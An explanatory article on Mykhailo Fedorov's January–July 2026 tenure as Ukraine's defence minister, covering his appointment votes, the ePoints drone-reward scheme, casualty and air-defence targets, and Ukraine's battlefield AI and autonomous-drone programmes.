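# Mykhailo Fedorov as Ukraine's Minister of Defence in 2026: appointment, priorities and dismissal

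## From the Ministry of Digital Transformation to the Ministry of Defence

Mykhailo Fedorov was Ukraine's Minister of Defence from 14 January to 15 July 2026, during Russia's full-scale invasion. He took the post at 34, younger than any previous defence minister, after running the Ministry of Digital Transformation since 2019. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy chose him to make the army more technological. Fedorov promised to do so by measuring results and directing money, equipment and promotions to those who achieved them. He lost the post after a dispute with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces.

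### The digital ministry and its war projects

Fedorov comes from Vasylivka, a Russian-occupied town in the Zaporizhzhia region. In 2019 he ran the digital side of Zelenskyy's presidential campaign, according to Rzheutska's *Ukraine's new defense minister Fedorov eyes army tech reform* (2026), published by the German broadcaster DW. He joined the government on 29 August 2019 as a deputy prime minister and Minister of Digital Transformation. On 17 July 2025 he became First Deputy Prime Minister and kept the ministry, according to UNN's *Fedorov became the new Minister of Defense* (2026).

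Zelenskyy had asked for a "state in a smartphone", and the new ministry's main product was Diia, an app and website where citizens keep identity documents and apply for public services. Fedorov summed up the ministry's record on 13 January 2026, when he asked the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, to accept his resignation as digital minister. According to the official transcript, the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма пленарного засідання 13 січня 2026 року* (2026), he said the app had 23 million users and Ukraine ranked fifth in the world for digital public services, up from 102nd in 2018. His ministry had also placed deputy heads for digitalisation in other government bodies to push the programme from inside.

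From 2022 the team spent much of its time on the war. It helped deploy Starlink terminals, which connect front-line units to SpaceX's satellite internet; foreign partners supplied 50,000 of them. It launched the Army of Drones, a programme to equip units with unmanned aircraft, and later the Drone Line, a defensive belt of drones meant to inflict maximum damage on Russian troops, as Dysa and Harmash reported in *Ukraine's new defence minister vows army reform and innovation* for Reuters. Its Brave1 programme gives grants to defence technology companies and runs an online market where units order equipment. By January 2026 Brave1 included more than 2,350 companies and had awarded over 730 grants worth about 2.6 billion hryvnias in total, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov appointed as Ukraine’s new Minister of Defence*. The team also started ePoints, which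 rewards units for confirmed hits with credit towards more equipment.

Most of these projects relied on private firms competing to supply the army. Fedorov told parliament that the government had cut taxes for manufacturers and allowed them a 25 per cent profit margin. He said Ukraine had gone from seven drone makers at the start of the invasion to 500, and from no companies building ground robots to more than 100. These figures count only firms and come from the minister who had promoted them, and the war would have drawn companies into the business under any minister. Fedorov gave much of the credit to entrepreneurs, volunteers and private donors. He had never commanded troops, and his projects had supplied the army from outside it.

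### What the minister controls

Ukrainian law requires the Minister of Defence to be a civilian. Parliament appoints the minister on the president's nomination, under Articles 85, 106 and 114 of the Constitution. The commander-in-chief, a soldier, holds a separate post and directs the fighting. The president ranks above both as Supreme Commander-in-Chief.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Systemic changes to strengthen Ukraine’s military*, the closing report of Fedorov's predecessor, Denys Shmyhal, illustrates the minister's work in practice. It covers new fixed-term service contracts, weapons purchases, the delivery of 2.2 million drones in six months, 45 billion dollars of partners' aid in 2025, and the army's digital systems, including DELTA, which combines and displays battlefield information. Shmyhal added in parliament that every battalion on combat duty had been receiving seven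 million hryvnias a month to buy its own drones and vehicles.

On the day of Fedorov's appointment, Roman Kostenko, a deputy from the opposition party Holos and secretary of the parliamentary defence committee, described the ministry's remit more broadly. According to the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма пленарного засідання 14 січня 2026 року* (2026), he said that the ministry makes the state's defence policy and that its system includes the armed forces, military intelligence and the State Special Transport Service. He listed recruitment, training, reserves, logistics, procurement and relations with the arms industry among its concerns.

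Roughly, the minister decides what the army receives and on what terms people serve in it, and the commander-in-chief decides how it fights. Some matters involve both. A rule about which brigades get more drones is a supply decision, but it also changes what a general can attempt at the front. Recruitment also involves both. Mykhailo Tsymbaliuk, a deputy from the opposition party Batkivshchyna, complained that the Ground Forces were filling the ranks of every other branch, and wanted the ministry to take political responsibility for the recruitment centres.

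Fedorov called for battalion-level performance data to guide both resource allocation and operational decisions, according to Chatham House's *How the dismissal of Ukraine’s popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy* (2026). A minister can claim authority over resource allocation, but operational decisions belong to the commander-in-chief, so Fedorov's programme involved both offices. When Zelenskyy removed Fedorov in July, he blamed a breakdown in communication between the ministry and Syrskyi, according to the German Marshall Fund comment *Zelenskyy’s “Own Goal”*.

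### The nomination and the votes

Zelenskyy proposed Fedorov as defence minister in his evening address of 2 January 2026, as part of a wider reshuffle. It followed a corruption scandal in the energy sector that had led Andriy Yermak, the president's powerful chief of staff, to resign in November. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, replaced Yermak. On 5 January the president met Fedorov to discuss changes at the ministry and gave him a week to bring draft decisions. Kizilov reported in *Technology at the centre* that Zelenskyy believed Russia's one significant advantage was the scale of its strikes and assaults, and that Ukraine had to answer with technology, new weapons and new tactics.

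Shmyhal had led the defence ministry for less than six months. Zelenskyy wanted him at the energy ministry, which had gone 55 days without a minister while Russian strikes left cities without heat and light. Davyd Arakhamia, who leads the deputies of the president's party, Servant of the People, told parliament that energy was in a far worse state than defence. Several opposition deputies objected to losing Shmyhal so soon. Solomiia Bobrovska of Holos asked for at least another six months to put the ministry in order before it went to someone who would build technology there.

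The votes then ran as follows. An appointment needs 226.

| Date | Question | Votes in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Shmyhal's resignation as Minister of Defence | 265 | Passed |
| 13 January | Fedorov's resignation as Minister of Digital Transformation | 270 | Passed |
| 13 January | Shmyhal's appointment as First Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Energy | 210 | Failed |
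| 13 January | Motion to take the defence appointment next | 206 | Failed |
| 14 January | Fedorov's appointment as Minister of Defence | 277 | Passed |
| 14 January | Shmyhal's appointment, second attempt | 248 | Passed |

Parliament did not vote on Fedorov's candidacy on 13 January. According to the Verkhovna Rada transcript, the vote that received 206 was on the order of business. After Shmyhal's defeat, Arakhamia asked deputies to move directly to the defence ministry, they declined, and the faction leaders agreed to adjourn until the next day. Some press reports, including Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Mykhailo Fedorov is confirmed as Ukraine’s new defence minister*, describe the 206 votes as a failed first vote on Fedorov himself. A timetable that Interfax-Ukraine published on 9 January in *Next week, Rada scheduled to consider personnel dismissals, appointments* (2026) had in any case put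 the dismissals on the first day and the appointments on the second. As a result, Ukraine had no defence minister for most of a day during the war.

Shmyhal fell 16 votes short mainly because only 153 of the 228 deputies from the president's own party, Servant of the People, voted for him. According to Bulin's *The Verkhovna Rada failed to appoint Denys Shmyhal*, 51 were absent, 22 did not vote and three abstained. The opposition parties Batkivshchyna, Holos and European Solidarity gave him no votes. Batkivshchyna's leader, the former prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko, told the chamber that her party would vote for dismissals and against any appointment.

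Marcin Jędrysiak, an analyst at Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), dates the party's indiscipline to well before that week. In OSW's *Ukraine* (2026), he writes that the problem had deepened since July 2025, when deputies resented taking the blame for a law that curbed the independence of anti-corruption agencies. Many had also tired of decisions handed down by the president's circle. The Kyiv Independent's *Parliament fails to appoint energy minister* (2026) quotes an anonymous deputy from the party, who said the result was a surprise and guessed that colleagues were "not very satisfied with something".

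On the night of 13 January, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) searched Batkivshchyna's offices, and Tymoshenko was then charged with bribing deputies, allegedly by offering 10,000 dollars a month. Investigators connect voting instructions found in the case file to the Fedorov and Shmyhal appointments, according to Ukrainian News. Tymoshenko rejected all the accusations before parliament the next morning. The charge does not establish how many votes, if any, were changed by bribes on 13 January, while the absences in the president's party are on record. Weak discipline is therefore the better-supported explanation, and it had more to do with Shmyhal and Zelenskyy than with Fedorov, who won 277 votes a day later.

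### The speech and the president's instructions

Before that vote Fedorov spoke for ten minutes. He described an army held back by paperwork, Soviet approaches, excessive bureaucracy and failures in supplying the front, and argued that nobody could fight with new technologies inside an old organisational structure. He played down his fame as the builder of Diia and said his team had worked on the war since 2022. The president, he said, had asked for a system that could stop Russia in the air and on the ground and make the war too expensive for it to continue. Fedorov planned to measure the effectiveness of everything, including leadership, and said a platoon commander who got good results should rise to command a company, then a battalion. Whoever helped to reach the war's goals would get resources, and "those who fail will leave the system," according to the English text of dev.ua's *Fedorov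 before being appointed Minister of Defense*.

Deputies pressed him hardest on soldiers' pay, which had not kept up with inflation since 2022. Fedorov would not name a date or a sum. He said he was taking over a ministry with 300 billion hryvnias less than the year before, two million Ukrainians on the wanted list and 200,000 soldiers absent without leave, and that he had to audit its finances first. Tsymbaliuk told him the country needed an army that put soldiers first, not another state in a smartphone.

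The conflict that would end Fedorov's term came up in parliament minutes after he took the oath. Mariana Bezuhla, a deputy elected for Servant of the People, said that Fedorov's promises on technology, leadership and honesty were impossible to fulfil with Syrskyi as commander-in-chief, and called for Syrskyi to resign as soon as possible. The speaker interrupted to ask what her point of procedure was. Her outburst shows that some in parliament already saw the programme and the general as incompatible, though it is little evidence of how Fedorov and Syrskyi themselves got on that day.

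Zelenskyy made air defence the new minister's first task, Vialko reported in *Zelenskyy unveils first priorities for Defense Ministry*. The second was to use more technology at the front, "in coordination with the military", to halt the Russian advance. Zelenskyy also wanted repairs to front-line logistics, a quick audit of defence finances, a guaranteed basic supply of drones for combat brigades, drones that could strike deeper behind Russian lines, and a plan for the recruitment centres. Because Fedorov had to coordinate with the military, he needed Syrskyi's agreement for the second task from the first day.

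### How observers read the move in January

Zelenskyy called the reshuffle a "two-track strategy" to strengthen Ukraine's position in peace talks and scale up technology in case the war went on. Budanov, who had negotiated prisoner exchanges with Russia, fitted the first track and Fedorov the second. According to the Chatham House comment *Zelenskyy’s reshuffle aims to neutralize political rivals, restore trust* (9 January 2026), the choice of Fedorov pointed to faster and larger weapons production at home. That would make Ukraine less dependent on slow Western deliveries, better able to sustain a war of attrition, and more valuable as a partner while Europe rearmed.

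The rival in that title is Budanov. Polls placed him among the three most trusted figures in the country, and one survey found he was likely to beat Zelenskyy in a run-off. The comment argues that a post in the president's office would therefore take him out of opposition and make him share the blame if talks failed. It makes no such argument about Fedorov. According to later Chatham House figures, public trust in Fedorov was 38 per cent around the time of his appointment, compared with 61 to 62 per cent for the president.

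The specialists Rzheutska quoted disagreed about Fedorov's suitability. Mykola Davydiuk, a political scientist, welcomed the appointment and counted the digital ministry among the few government agencies with good results. He thought changing even a tenth of the defence ministry in the same way would benefit everyone. Tetiana Nikolayenko, deputy head of the public anti-corruption council at the defence ministry, was less hopeful. She objected to the constant changes of minister in wartime and warned that a few cans of rotten food, faulty mines or bad uniforms could ruin Fedorov however good his numbers were.

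Oleksandr Hara, an expert on international and security policy at the Ukrainian Center for Defense Strategies, thought Fedorov was more useful as minister of digital transformation. He argued that curbing corruption would take not only digitalisation but also procurement reform, changes across the state administration and an inspectorate supervised by parliament. He added that many of the arms makers' problems lay outside the defence ministry's remit, above all the export limits that kept companies from earning enough to invest in development. Fedorov largely agreed about exports. He had told deputies that firms were leaving the country and that a properly managed opening of exports would help to keep them. He cited the president as the source of the idea, which supports Hara's point that the decision was not the minister's alone.

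Ihor Reiterovych, an independent political scientist in Kyiv, saw Fedorov's distance from the ministry's internal groups of influence as an advantage because it left him freer to replace people. He argued that Fedorov could change the system quickly if parliament supported him and the president gave him free rein. Parliament backed Fedorov on 14 January by a margin of 51 votes. Free rein was harder to secure because Zelenskyy would have to side with him whenever the ministry and the army command disagreed.

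## Drones, air defence and the casualty target

### The numbers Fedorov set

On 20 January, six days after taking office, Fedorov told journalists that the army's target was to kill 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, up from 35,000 in December 2025. Zelenskyy, who wanted the same number, called it the "optimal level" because Russia would then lose more men than it could send as reinforcements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

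Reports of the briefing describe the 35,000 losses differently. Kabachynskyi (2026), in *We Know the War From the Battlefield, Not Offices*, called them "irreversible losses", a term that can include soldiers too badly hurt to return. Ukrinform's *Enemy can be stopped by 50,000 casualties per month, effective defense management* quotes Fedorov directly as saying that 35,000 "were killed" and that video verified every loss. Interfax-Ukraine's *Strategic goal is to eliminate 50,000 Russian soldiers per month* (2026) uses the same wording, so he almost certainly said "killed".

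On 26 January Zelenskyy described the same 35,000 as "killed and badly wounded", according to Novyny.LIVE's *Zelensky reveals Russia's December battlefield losses* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* notes that Syrskyi had estimated about 110,000 Russian dead in 2025, or roughly 9,000 a month. Fedorov's target of 50,000 therefore makes sense only if it includes the seriously wounded as well as the dead.

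On 24 February, the fourth anniversary of the invasion, Fedorov published the War Plan. ArmyInform's *Strengthening Defense Alongside Diplomacy* lists its three goals. The first was to close the sky by identifying every aerial threat in real time and intercepting at least 95 per cent of missiles and drones. The second was to raise Russian losses for each square kilometre taken to more than 200, from 156 in the Donetsk region, a level Fedorov said would make further advance impossible. The third was to cut Russia's income from oil, which it sells through a "shadow fleet" of tankers, until its budget deficit became the largest in its history. The ministry could do little about oil alone, because this goal relied on tighter sanctions and joint action with partners at sea.

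### From a filmed hit to a new drone

To earn ePoints, a crew films its strike, and the unit submits a claim with at least two supporting videos. In a case from April, the attack drone filmed its approach to a soldier, and a surveillance drone filmed his body. After verification, the unit receives points based on the target. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, the unit then chooses from more than 800 products on Brave1 Market and orders directly from the manufacturer, and the state handles payment and delivery.

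The point values steer units towards particular targets. In an early version, destroying a tank earned 40 points and killing a soldier earned six, according to a Euromaidan Press summary of *Politico*'s reporting. By August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, a soldier told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That autumn officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, explained that Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small infantry groups forward. Killing a soldier now earns 12 points and wounding one earns eight, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*.

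December's high count followed the change in points, as expected if the incentive worked. But Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less natural cover, so the timing alone is not enough to determine how much the points contributed.

By late April, units had ordered equipment worth about 14 billion hryvnias through the scheme in 2026, and about 95 per cent of drone units took part, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). In June the ministry said units had ordered more than 500,000 drones and 33 billion hryvnias of equipment since the updated scheme began less than a year earlier. The scheme adds to ordinary state supply, which is much larger; Shmyhal had reported 2.2 million drones in six months.

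The ministry also gets data from ePoints on which weapons work, at what depth and for which crews, and it uses verified footage to train AI models. But the scheme mainly records successes. A crew that needs 30 drones to hit a vehicle submits the same kind of video and earns the same points as a crew that needs three.

Mission Control supplies the missing flight data. Under an order Fedorov signed at the end of January, every crew enters its drone type, launch point, route and mission, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. Combined with purchase and delivery records, these entries let officials trace a drone from the contract to its last flight and, in principle, work out how many drones crews use for each hit. Commanders from battalion level up to the General Staff can see the results within minutes.

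Crews had filed more than 150,000 mission reports by early March, and the system reached all corps and force groupings later that month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. The ministry abolished two older reports that could take a busy unit several hours to fill in. It also said it had deployed in two months what usually takes years, although Fedorov had said in January that the functions had been in development for two years.

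### Why the best units scored so high

In his speech to parliament on 14 January, Fedorov said that the top 50 of 400 units caused 70 per cent of enemy casualties, dev.ua reported. On those figures, the average top unit caused about 16 times as many casualties as the average unit among the other 350. Fedorov took the gap as a sign of how much the weaker units could improve.

The gap is a poor measure of skill. A unit under daily assault sees far more targets than one in a quiet sector, and the units may differ in size. Drone supply also affects results. Fedorov told deputies the same day that 80 per cent of drone supplies went to a limited number of units, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to get analogues of Russian Molniia drones*. If those were the top 50, they would have caused 70 per cent of the casualties with 80 per cent of the drones. The rest would have caused 30 per cent with 20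 per cent, or about 1.7 times as many casualties per drone. Fedorov did not say which units got the drones, so the real ratio is unknown. The army command later objected to ranking units by data at all.

His remedy, promised as one of his first decisions, was a guaranteed minimum supply for every brigade, including the Territorial Defence Forces, so that commanders could plan months ahead. In his farewell message of 15 July, he said that all combat brigades and corps would receive predictable deliveries from that month, according to Hromadske's *Fedorov confirms he is stepping down as defense minister* (2026). Because the guarantee was due to begin in the month he lost his job, its results under him cannot be judged. It was also needed to offset ePoints, which gives more equipment to units that already score well, because a poorly supplied unit needs drones before it can earn any points.

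Fedorov also wanted more drone assault units, which fight mainly with technology and follow their own doctrine. He told parliament that a regiment of this kind had led the recapture of Kupiansk, and he later praised an operation there by the unit Code 9.2 without giving details. By July he had started a support programme for such units. Zelenskyy said in April that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position without losses, using only drones and ground robots. He gave neither the place nor the date, so outsiders could not check the claim.

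### Russian losses up to July 2026

Ukraine publishes two counts of Russian losses. The Ministry of Defence counts soldiers killed or seriously wounded in strikes that it has verified in DELTA. The General Staff's estimate also includes the missing and captured, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 42,000 Russian losses recorded in July, marking 2026 high* (2026).

| Month, 2026 | Ministry of Defence | General Staff |
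|---|---|---|
| January | about 30,000 | 31,710 |
| February | – | 26,090 |
| March | 35,351 | 31,960 |
| April | 35,203 | 32,980 |
| May | 31,530 | 33,760 |
| June | under 28,000 | 39,290 |
| July | 30,957 | 42,860 |

The January figure in the first column is Zelenskyy's, reported in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces eliminate 30,000 invaders in January* (2026). The March and April figures come from Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats* (2026), the May figure from UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026), and the July figure from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *In July, Russia lost almost 31,000 troops*. The June figure follows from Levytska's *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July* (2026), which reported that drone units hit over 3,000 more soldiers in July than in June. *In July 2026,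 Russian troops suffered record losses* (2026) lists the General Staff's series.

Neither count came near 50,000 while Fedorov was minister. The ministry's highest monthly count under him, in March, was only 2 per cent above December's 34,544. The ministry's count peaked in spring, while the General Staff's rose to a record in July. Summer foliage might hide some hits from cameras and lower the verified count, but it cannot explain why the ministry's March figure was about 3,400 higher than the General Staff's, which covers a broader category.

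Independent estimates are too imprecise to verify the monthly figures. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, put Russian deaths in 2025 at 100,000 or more, close to Syrskyi's estimate, while the Euromaidan Press analysis put them at 182,000. In the Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish team that analyses the war, said exact Russian losses were hard to confirm. He added that nobody could tell how many of the wounded returned to the front, but he thought the trend favoured Ukraine.

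The ministry's figure for Russian losses per square kilometre taken rose from 67 in October to 165 in January, 244 in February and 254 in March, then fell to 179 in April. It exceeded the benchmark of 200 in February and March, yet Russian troops still took some ground in both months. The ratio also depends heavily on whose map is used to measure the area. Dividing April's losses by 179 implies that Russia took almost 200 square kilometres, but Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, April 22, 2026* (2026) found a small net loss of Russian-held territory in the four weeks to 21 April. When an advance nearly stops, the ratio rises sharply even if losses barely change. For June, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026) calculated about 1,298 casualties per square kilometre, using the General Staff's losses and its own estimate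 of the ground Russia had seized or infiltrated.

There is good evidence for the slowdown, but drone points were only one possible cause. In early February Fedorov persuaded Elon Musk to block unauthorised Russian use of Starlink, which disrupted Russian communications during a Ukrainian counterattack in the south-east. On 27 May he launched "Logistics Lockdown", with five billion hryvnias for drones that hit depots, command posts and supply roads well behind the front. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s most effective defense minister* (2026) credits these drones with effectively cutting the land route to Crimea, where fuel, power and water ran short. Both measures weakened Russian forces in ways that casualty counts would mostly not show.

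### Interceptors and the 95 per cent goal

Fedorov wanted to counter Shaheds with cheap drones that could destroy them in flight. In February 2025 his digital ministry invited every company developing an interceptor to try it in the Chernihiv area and paid $20,000 for each Shahed shot down. Successful companies could use the money to expand. Nobody believed in the idea at the time, Fedorov said, but the army would receive 40,000 interceptors in January 2026 alone.

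In May he announced that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*. The ministry's other figures suggest that this was mainly because Ukraine had more interceptors, not because each one was hitting more often, as Kabachynskyi implied by calling it a doubled success rate. Monthly Shahed launches had risen by 35 per cent, so interceptors were bringing down about 2.7 times as many as before. Deliveries of interceptors had grown 2.6 times over the same period.

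Fedorov also brought in Pavlo Yelizarov as deputy commander of the Air Force. Yelizarov had built a successful drone unit called Lasar's Group. After each mass attack, the Air Force and its units now traced the path of every missile and drone and worked out why some had got through. Businesses could form their own air defence groups, and 27 companies had joined by May, though the groups already in action had reportedly destroyed only about 20 drones.

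In his farewell message, Fedorov said that the reviews and Yelizarov's appointment had helped to raise interception from 83 to 91 per cent for drones and from 47 to 87 per cent for cruise missiles. Outside analysis broadly supports the drone figures. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that 17 per cent of the drones launched that December reached a target, which matches his initial figure of 83 per cent. Russia Matters cites a Belfer Center analysis that put interception at 92 per cent in March. These estimates are only partly independent, because they rely on the Ukrainian air force's daily tallies.

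The 91 per cent rate was also largely a recovery from an earlier decline. Interception of long-range drones had fallen from 98 per cent in February 2025 to as low as 80 per cent that October, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Decoys make the overall rate look better. Among drones built to strike, 28 per cent got through in December 2025.

Even if Ukraine stopped the full 95 per cent, it would remain exposed. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted about 56,700 Russian air attacks on civilian targets in 2025. If 5 per cent had got through, that would have been about 2,835, or nearly eight a day. The Euromaidan Press analysis projects 96,700 long-range drones alone for 2026, of which about 13 a day would get through at the same rate.

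The goal also combined weapons that differ greatly in how hard they are to intercept. Long-range drones made up 96 per cent of the attacks that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted in 2025, so Ukraine could stop 99 per cent of the drones and no missiles and still reach 95 per cent overall. The main weakness was against ballistic missiles. Ukraine intercepted only 10.2 per cent of them in 2026, according to *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS. Cheap interceptors were no help against them, and Ukraine was critically short of PAC-3 missiles for its American-made Patriot systems. Fedorov contracted for an older type of Patriot missile and applied for European credit to buy PAC-3s, but new supplies would take time to arrive.

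Civilians were no safer at the end of his term. United Nations monitors counted at least 293 civilians killed and 1,990 injured in June 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 20, 2026* (2026) called this toll a record high and linked it partly to Russia's long-range strikes.

### Objections to the scoring and the target

A scheme that rewards filmed hits undervalues work that is hard to film. Infantry who hold a trench for a month, or an electronic warfare crew that makes a Russian drone miss, may have nothing to submit. A strike deep behind the lines can matter more than one on a lone soldier, but it is harder to get a second drone there to record the result.

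The ministry partly addressed this problem by also awarding points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system* added snipers, mobile air defence teams and army aviation, and a bonus for new tactics. Fedorov defended the scheme as "clear incentives, fair rewards" and a quick way to spread what worked. Lieutenant Colonel Denys Poliachenko, who heads unmanned systems in the 7th Corps, said that crews liked earning the means to get equipment while defending the country. However, the additions all cover tasks with verifiable results, so units still earn no points for holding a trench.

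Zelenskyy had justified the casualty target of 50,000 as the level at which Russia's losses would exceed its reinforcements. By May, Fedorov was saying that Russia had already lost more troops than it could mobilise for five months in a row, with losses of around 35,000 a month or fewer. If he was right, Ukraine had already achieved what the target was meant to achieve, and Russia was still fighting. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, accepted that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but told The Washington Post that it was "not going to run out of manpower". Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment thought the losses kept Russia from building reserves, which is a gain for Ukraine, but he also said that killing infantry would not be enough to win the war and that strikes deeper behind the front mattered more.

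Fedorov came close to agreeing in June, when he told a conference at RUSI, a British defence institute, that Ukraine would be at a disadvantage in a conventional war of attrition and had to rely on "asymmetric steps" and faster innovation, according to Petrov (2026) in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*. The War Plan, with its goals for the air and the Russian economy, fits that view better than the January target does. When asked to imagine 50,000 losses a month, he had told journalists only that "we will see what happens to the enemy."

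## Battlefield data and military AI

Fedorov expected artificial intelligence to supply many of these asymmetric steps. He told parliament on 14 January that hundreds of AI products were already in use at the front. According to dev.ua, he also said Ukraine was moving towards "full autonomy on the battlefield", from machine vision and data analysis to drone swarms. He wanted Ukraine to be the first country able to predict enemy attacks with AI and neutralise them. He gave no number or date for these goals, unlike his targets for casualties and interceptions.

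Fedorov had been more cautious in July 2025, when he acknowledged that fully autonomous drones might still be years away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025). A new Russian unit, Rubicon, was hunting Ukrainian drone crews, and his first aim was to let a pilot fly a front-line drone from any city in the country. By June 2026 he was describing the next step as cheap drones that "will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI* (2026). He reasoned that Russia would eventually find a defence against Ukraine's mid-range strikes and that Ukraine would then need something new. Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reported that Budanov, who was also close to the president, had called for drones that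 identify targets independently at a security conference in April.

### What was in use in 2026

Image recognition was the most developed use of AI. Software marks vehicles, guns and soldiers in drone video, and a person decides what to do about them. In *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times article, Kramer (2026) described AI in Ukrainian weapons as still in its infancy and most helpful for tasks such as spotting a camouflaged tank in a forest. The system in DELTA handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry did not give a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how much human checking the system's detections need.

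Some drones can guide themselves in the last part of a flight. The pilot picks a target, and the drone follows and hits it without further steering, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Drones that can navigate autonomously are three to four times more likely to hit, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The ministry and Brave1 tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed and were recommended for procurement, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

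The test was lenient, since a company needed only two hits in three attempts and a module that hit half the time had an even chance of passing. In the same undated announcement, the ministry reported that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but without the number of strikes, readers cannot tell how common they had become.

AI also helps staff officers plan operations and analyse Russian missile attacks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026). In May, after meeting Alex Karp, the head of the American data analysis company Palantir, Fedorov said Ukraine was working with the firm on systems to study air attacks, process intelligence and plan strikes deep inside Russia. These decision-support tools came closest to his goal of predicting attacks, but they were still far from a single system. Danylo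 Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, thought full integration across the battlefield might take several more years, according to Gatopoulos and Arhirova's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* for the Associated Press.

Accounts differ on how established Ukraine's use of drone swarms is. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* cites analysts who told The Wall Street Journal that Ukraine was the first country known to use them routinely in combat. The software came from Swarmer, a Ukrainian start-up backed by Brave1. But in June 2026, in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy*, Tsvok still described swarms as pilot projects that needed further development. Both accounts could be right if a few units used small swarms regularly and the rest of the army did not.

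Weapons that choose targets without human involvement were rarer still. In 2024 a Ukrainian team reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal called it a one-off test. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) attributes the story to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who spoke to New Scientist, so the evidence for it is not strong.

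Two weeks after his dismissal, Fedorov described a more recent weapon in an interview with Kramer (2026), published as *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. He said that a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, had taken part in test strikes in occupied Crimea. It was not being mass-produced. By the end of his term, then, Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous drone, but the AI it used every day still relied on a person to pick the target.

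### How Avengers Labs works

To recognise tanks, a model has to learn from many pictures in which someone has already marked them. Ukraine has an unusual supply of such pictures. More than 9,000 of its drones fly every day, collecting terabytes of footage, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, and the army also records data from acoustic sensors and electronic warfare equipment. Most of the training material reaches the ministry through DELTA, while ePoints claims add footage of strikes and Mission Control logs add flight records.

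People then label the objects in the footage. The ministry counts 5 million labelled frames, which show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aircraft such as Shaheds. Kramer wrote of 5 million videos, but the ministry, which runs the platform, specifies frames, meaning single images. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make about 56 hours of video. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that Ukraine had gathered some 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024. The labelled frames come from tens of thousands of flights, so they are far more varied than 56 hours of continuous film, but they are still a small selection of the footage.

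A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Walrus told Euromaidan Press that labelling data and training models were the slowest and most expensive parts of developing AI, and that good labels mattered far more than a good model. Few private companies could produce a labelled dataset of this size on their own.

In the last step, an approved company trains its own model on the ministry's platform, Avengers Labs. The team behind DELTA built the platform so that developers could use the labelled images without direct access to the source databases. Developers cannot take the footage off the platform.

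The cabinet authorised the scheme on 12 March 2026 as an "experimental project", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Under Resolution No. 310, Ukrainian companies can apply and partner countries can join. An applicant must not be under sanctions or own a business in Russia, and it must stay out of occupied territory. Its owners and managers must have no ties to Russia. In return, Ukraine receives the models developers train on its data, Kramer reported. Fedorov called this "a win-win approach" and expected it to speed up Ukraine's own work on autonomous systems. It was unclear at the launch whether companies would also pay, according to Macaulay's *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (2026).

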